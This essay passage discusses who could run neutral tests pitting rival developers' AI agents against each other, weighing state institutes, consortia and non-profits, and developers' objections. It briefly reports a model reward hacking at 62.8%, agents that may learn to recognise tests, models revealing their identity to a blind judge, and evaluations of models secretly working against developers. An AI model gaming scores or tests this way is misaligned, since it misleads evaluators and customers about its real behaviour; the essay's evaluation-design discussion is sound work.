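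The UK government's research agency ARIA is already funding an Arena where AI agents will run organizations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, and teams will compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool. The Arena is part of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* program, which has nearly £50 million in funding. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice advertised up to £10 million over up to three years to design and build the Arena.

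ARIA planned to launch the testbed in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to go live in early 2027. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it with ARIA, which has published an initial specification and asked for comments.

The Arena may well bring agents from different developers together, since competing teams will probably choose different models. But a competition is a poor substitute for a designed test, because teams will pick the configurations they expect to win, and several may pick the same model. To compare developers, ARIA would have to assign some pairings itself, repeat them and publish the failures along with the winners. It could reserve a few days after each competition for this.

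ARIA is a research funder, not a safety institute. No safety institute appears to run a standing testbed for rival developers' agents, though AISI, CAISI and the Singapore and Korea institutes have most of the skills needed to run one.

### What a host would have to arrange

Suppose a host wants to run the laptop negotiation with all eight developers.

A host would need eight access agreements, one with each developer. Without a host, the developers would need 28 for every pair to test each other. Each agreement with the host would permit tests against competitors, let the host keep the transcripts and forbid anyone from training on them. Commercial rivals can already agree on such terms when both benefit. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the new contract between OpenAI and SpaceX includes stronger protections for how SpaceX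 may use the models and their outputs.

Each developer would then name a snapshot and keep it available until the host had finished the tests and checked the results. Companies that deploy agents could give the host their prompt templates in confidence, with the prices removed. The host would publish how each kind of instruction affected the results, but not the text of the prompts.

The host needs only modest computing if it tests a sample. In the 45,000-run plan, each developer's agents would take part in about 11,250 negotiations and read at most 1.8 billion tokens, which would take 75 hours at 400,000 tokens a minute. Staff, buildings and security will probably cost far more than the plan's $49,000 of model use, as ARIA's £10 million contract suggests. Each developer could reserve the same quota for the host, so that no agent loses a negotiation because its requests are waiting in a queue.

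The host would also need to set publication rules before anyone sees a result. Suppose eight agents exceed their clients' limits in 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 8% and 12% of runs, for an average of 4%. If the two worst developers may withdraw, the published average falls to 2% and the market looks twice as safe as it is. The host could give developers 30 days to point out factual errors and could publish their replies, but developers should not be able to remove a valid result.

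Three kinds of organization could take on this work. They would handle the main choices differently.

| Choice | State institute | Industry consortium | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public money, which a government can cut | Fees from the companies under test | Grants or companies' fees |
| Legal basis for access | Agreements, or powers granted by law | Membership rules | Agreements only |
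| Fixed snapshots | Can request them, with some political weight | Members can promise them to each other | Depends on goodwill |
| Confidential prompts | Secure systems, but companies may fear disclosure to regulators | Companies may fear disclosure to rivals | Depends on the staff and security it can afford |
| Shared quotas | Can buy them or negotiate for them | Easiest to arrange | May depend on donated use |
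| Scenarios | Likely to favor crime and national security | Members may avoid embarrassing ones | Widest choice |
| Publication | Possible political pressure | Members may seek a veto | Free to publish, but may lose access afterwards |
| Security | Experience with dangerous tests | Members' engineers and equipment | Probably the weakest without a large budget |

An industry consortium could start fastest. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, already brings together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers to work on safety. But its members would pay for the test, supply the agents and decide what to publish, so a favorable result would convince few outsiders.

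A non-profit would be freer to criticize, provided it didn't depend on the companies it assessed. Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions about outside evaluators' independence persist as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. Gray Swan gives some reason for optimism, although it is a company. Google DeepMind co-sponsored its 2025 contest, but Gray Swan's public tracker of AI risks still shows a poor result for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring. The model did this at a rate of 62.8%, the worst result in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan pays for the public assessments itself and has the final say on its conclusions, though it also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it scores.

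A state institute is probably the best first host, since it sells no agents and several developers already give AISI special access. Its main weakness is that it might neglect ordinary commercial failures such as misunderstood deadlines, since the international exercise covered leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. Academics and consumer groups could propose scenarios that test for these failures, for the institute to run. Public institutes can have security failures too, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed, so the host would need controls like those AISI has since adopted.

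### Objections from developers

Developers may tune their agents to the test. Gray Swan gave the labs that co-sponsored its 2025 contest the full set of attacks so that they could build their own evaluations. Sharing attacks helps developers fix faults, and customers benefit if an agent learns to check every claim of authorization. Tuning becomes a problem when an agent learns to recognize the test itself. As with a reference panel, the host should keep some scenarios secret. If an agent improves only on the published scenarios, its developer has probably tuned it to them.

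They may also withhold their best models. The proposed deal between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models, and the 2025 exercise used only public ones. This matters less than it seems for the laptop test, because customers also use released models. Testing before release could catch problems earlier, but each message sent to a rival's API would reveal something about the new model. The host could first pair the unreleased model with open-weight agents on its own machines, then add rivals' closed agents on release day.

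Leaks are a more serious concern. Ehsan points out that a competitor with access to a model can learn where it fails and collect outputs for distillation. When a neutral host runs the pairing, the competitor doesn't choose the questions and needn't see the answers. It would receive its own agent's failures and the overall figures. But the competitor's API still has to process each message, so the agreements must forbid the competitor from keeping or studying that traffic. The host can't fully verify compliance for a closed model, and companies may reasonably refuse to use confidential prompts until the host has run a few rounds without them.

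Ehsan also reports Elon Musk's warning that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. Someone suing the company could use a rival's written warning. Developers have reason to worry about lawsuits, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. But refusing a test that competitors had accepted could also look bad in court. A common procedure for disputing and correcting faults would at least record the company's response alongside the warning.

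Antitrust law may worry lawyers more than engineers. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, a Norwegian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an antitrust exemption for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate on safety. This is one company's opinion and doesn't bind regulators. The risk also depends on what the companies share or decide together. Sharing failure rates from an outside host is easier to defend than jointly delaying products or exchanging future prices. In the laptop test, prompts from competing shops could reveal their discounts and lowest acceptable prices, which is another reason to leave those figures out of the templates.

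A testbed could also hurt smaller developers. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories could certify each other and raise the cost of entry. If large buyers began to demand the host's approval, a start-up that couldn't afford the test would lose sales. To reduce this risk, the host could charge fees according to revenue, let any developer join on the same terms and publish measurements without awarding a pass.

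Another objection is that developers will demand a veto. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offers a partial compromise. Seven of its 22 models stayed anonymous at the laboratories' request, but Gray Swan published their scores under code names, so readers could still see the full range of results. Attackers' success rates against these models ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%. Anonymity is harder to preserve in a negotiation, because an agent may mention its developer in a transcript. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic found that models occasionally identified themselves to a judge that was not supposed to know. A company choosing a purchasing agent also needs to know which developer made each one, so anonymity should expire, perhaps after six months.

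Export rules, politics or other companies' lists of supported countries could shut out developers in some countries. The 13-model contest shows that a Western host can include Chinese developers. If a Chinese model has open weights, the host can run it on its own machines, so no messages from Claude or GPT need to reach servers in China. This doesn't help with closed Chinese models, and it doesn't test the service that Chinese customers use. Hosting would be even harder for an institute in a country that OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't serve. Two hosts could run the same scenarios with the models available to each, and both include a few of the same open-weight agents to link the results.

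### Whether current pledges and laws would cover it

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much of the access employees have. ITPro reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

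None of these tasks, as reported, involves negotiating with a rival's agent. Transluce could point out that such tests are missing, but OpenAI would still need another developer's agreement to run them. An evaluator working inside two companies might be able to pair their agents if both contracts allowed it. The pledges therefore make joint tests easier to arrange but don't require them.

ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company can keep that promise by having someone inspect its own controls. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI's description of it mentions no requirement to supply an agent for a competitor's test.

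The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider when they look for serious risks. A developer could use results from a neutral testbed as part of that work. But the code doesn't require tests with a competitor's model, so the developer could instead study two copies of its own.

Ehsan argues that cross-testing can't stay voluntary, because exposing its faults harms a company immediately while the benefits spread across the industry. Legislation could change these incentives, but large customers could act sooner. A retailer that buys from hundreds of suppliers could require a joint test before they connect to its purchasing agent, much as Reid and colleagues propose for organizations that share an agreement. Suppliers would then have a reason to ask their models' developers for fixed snapshots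 and permission to test, and developers that refused would risk losing sales.
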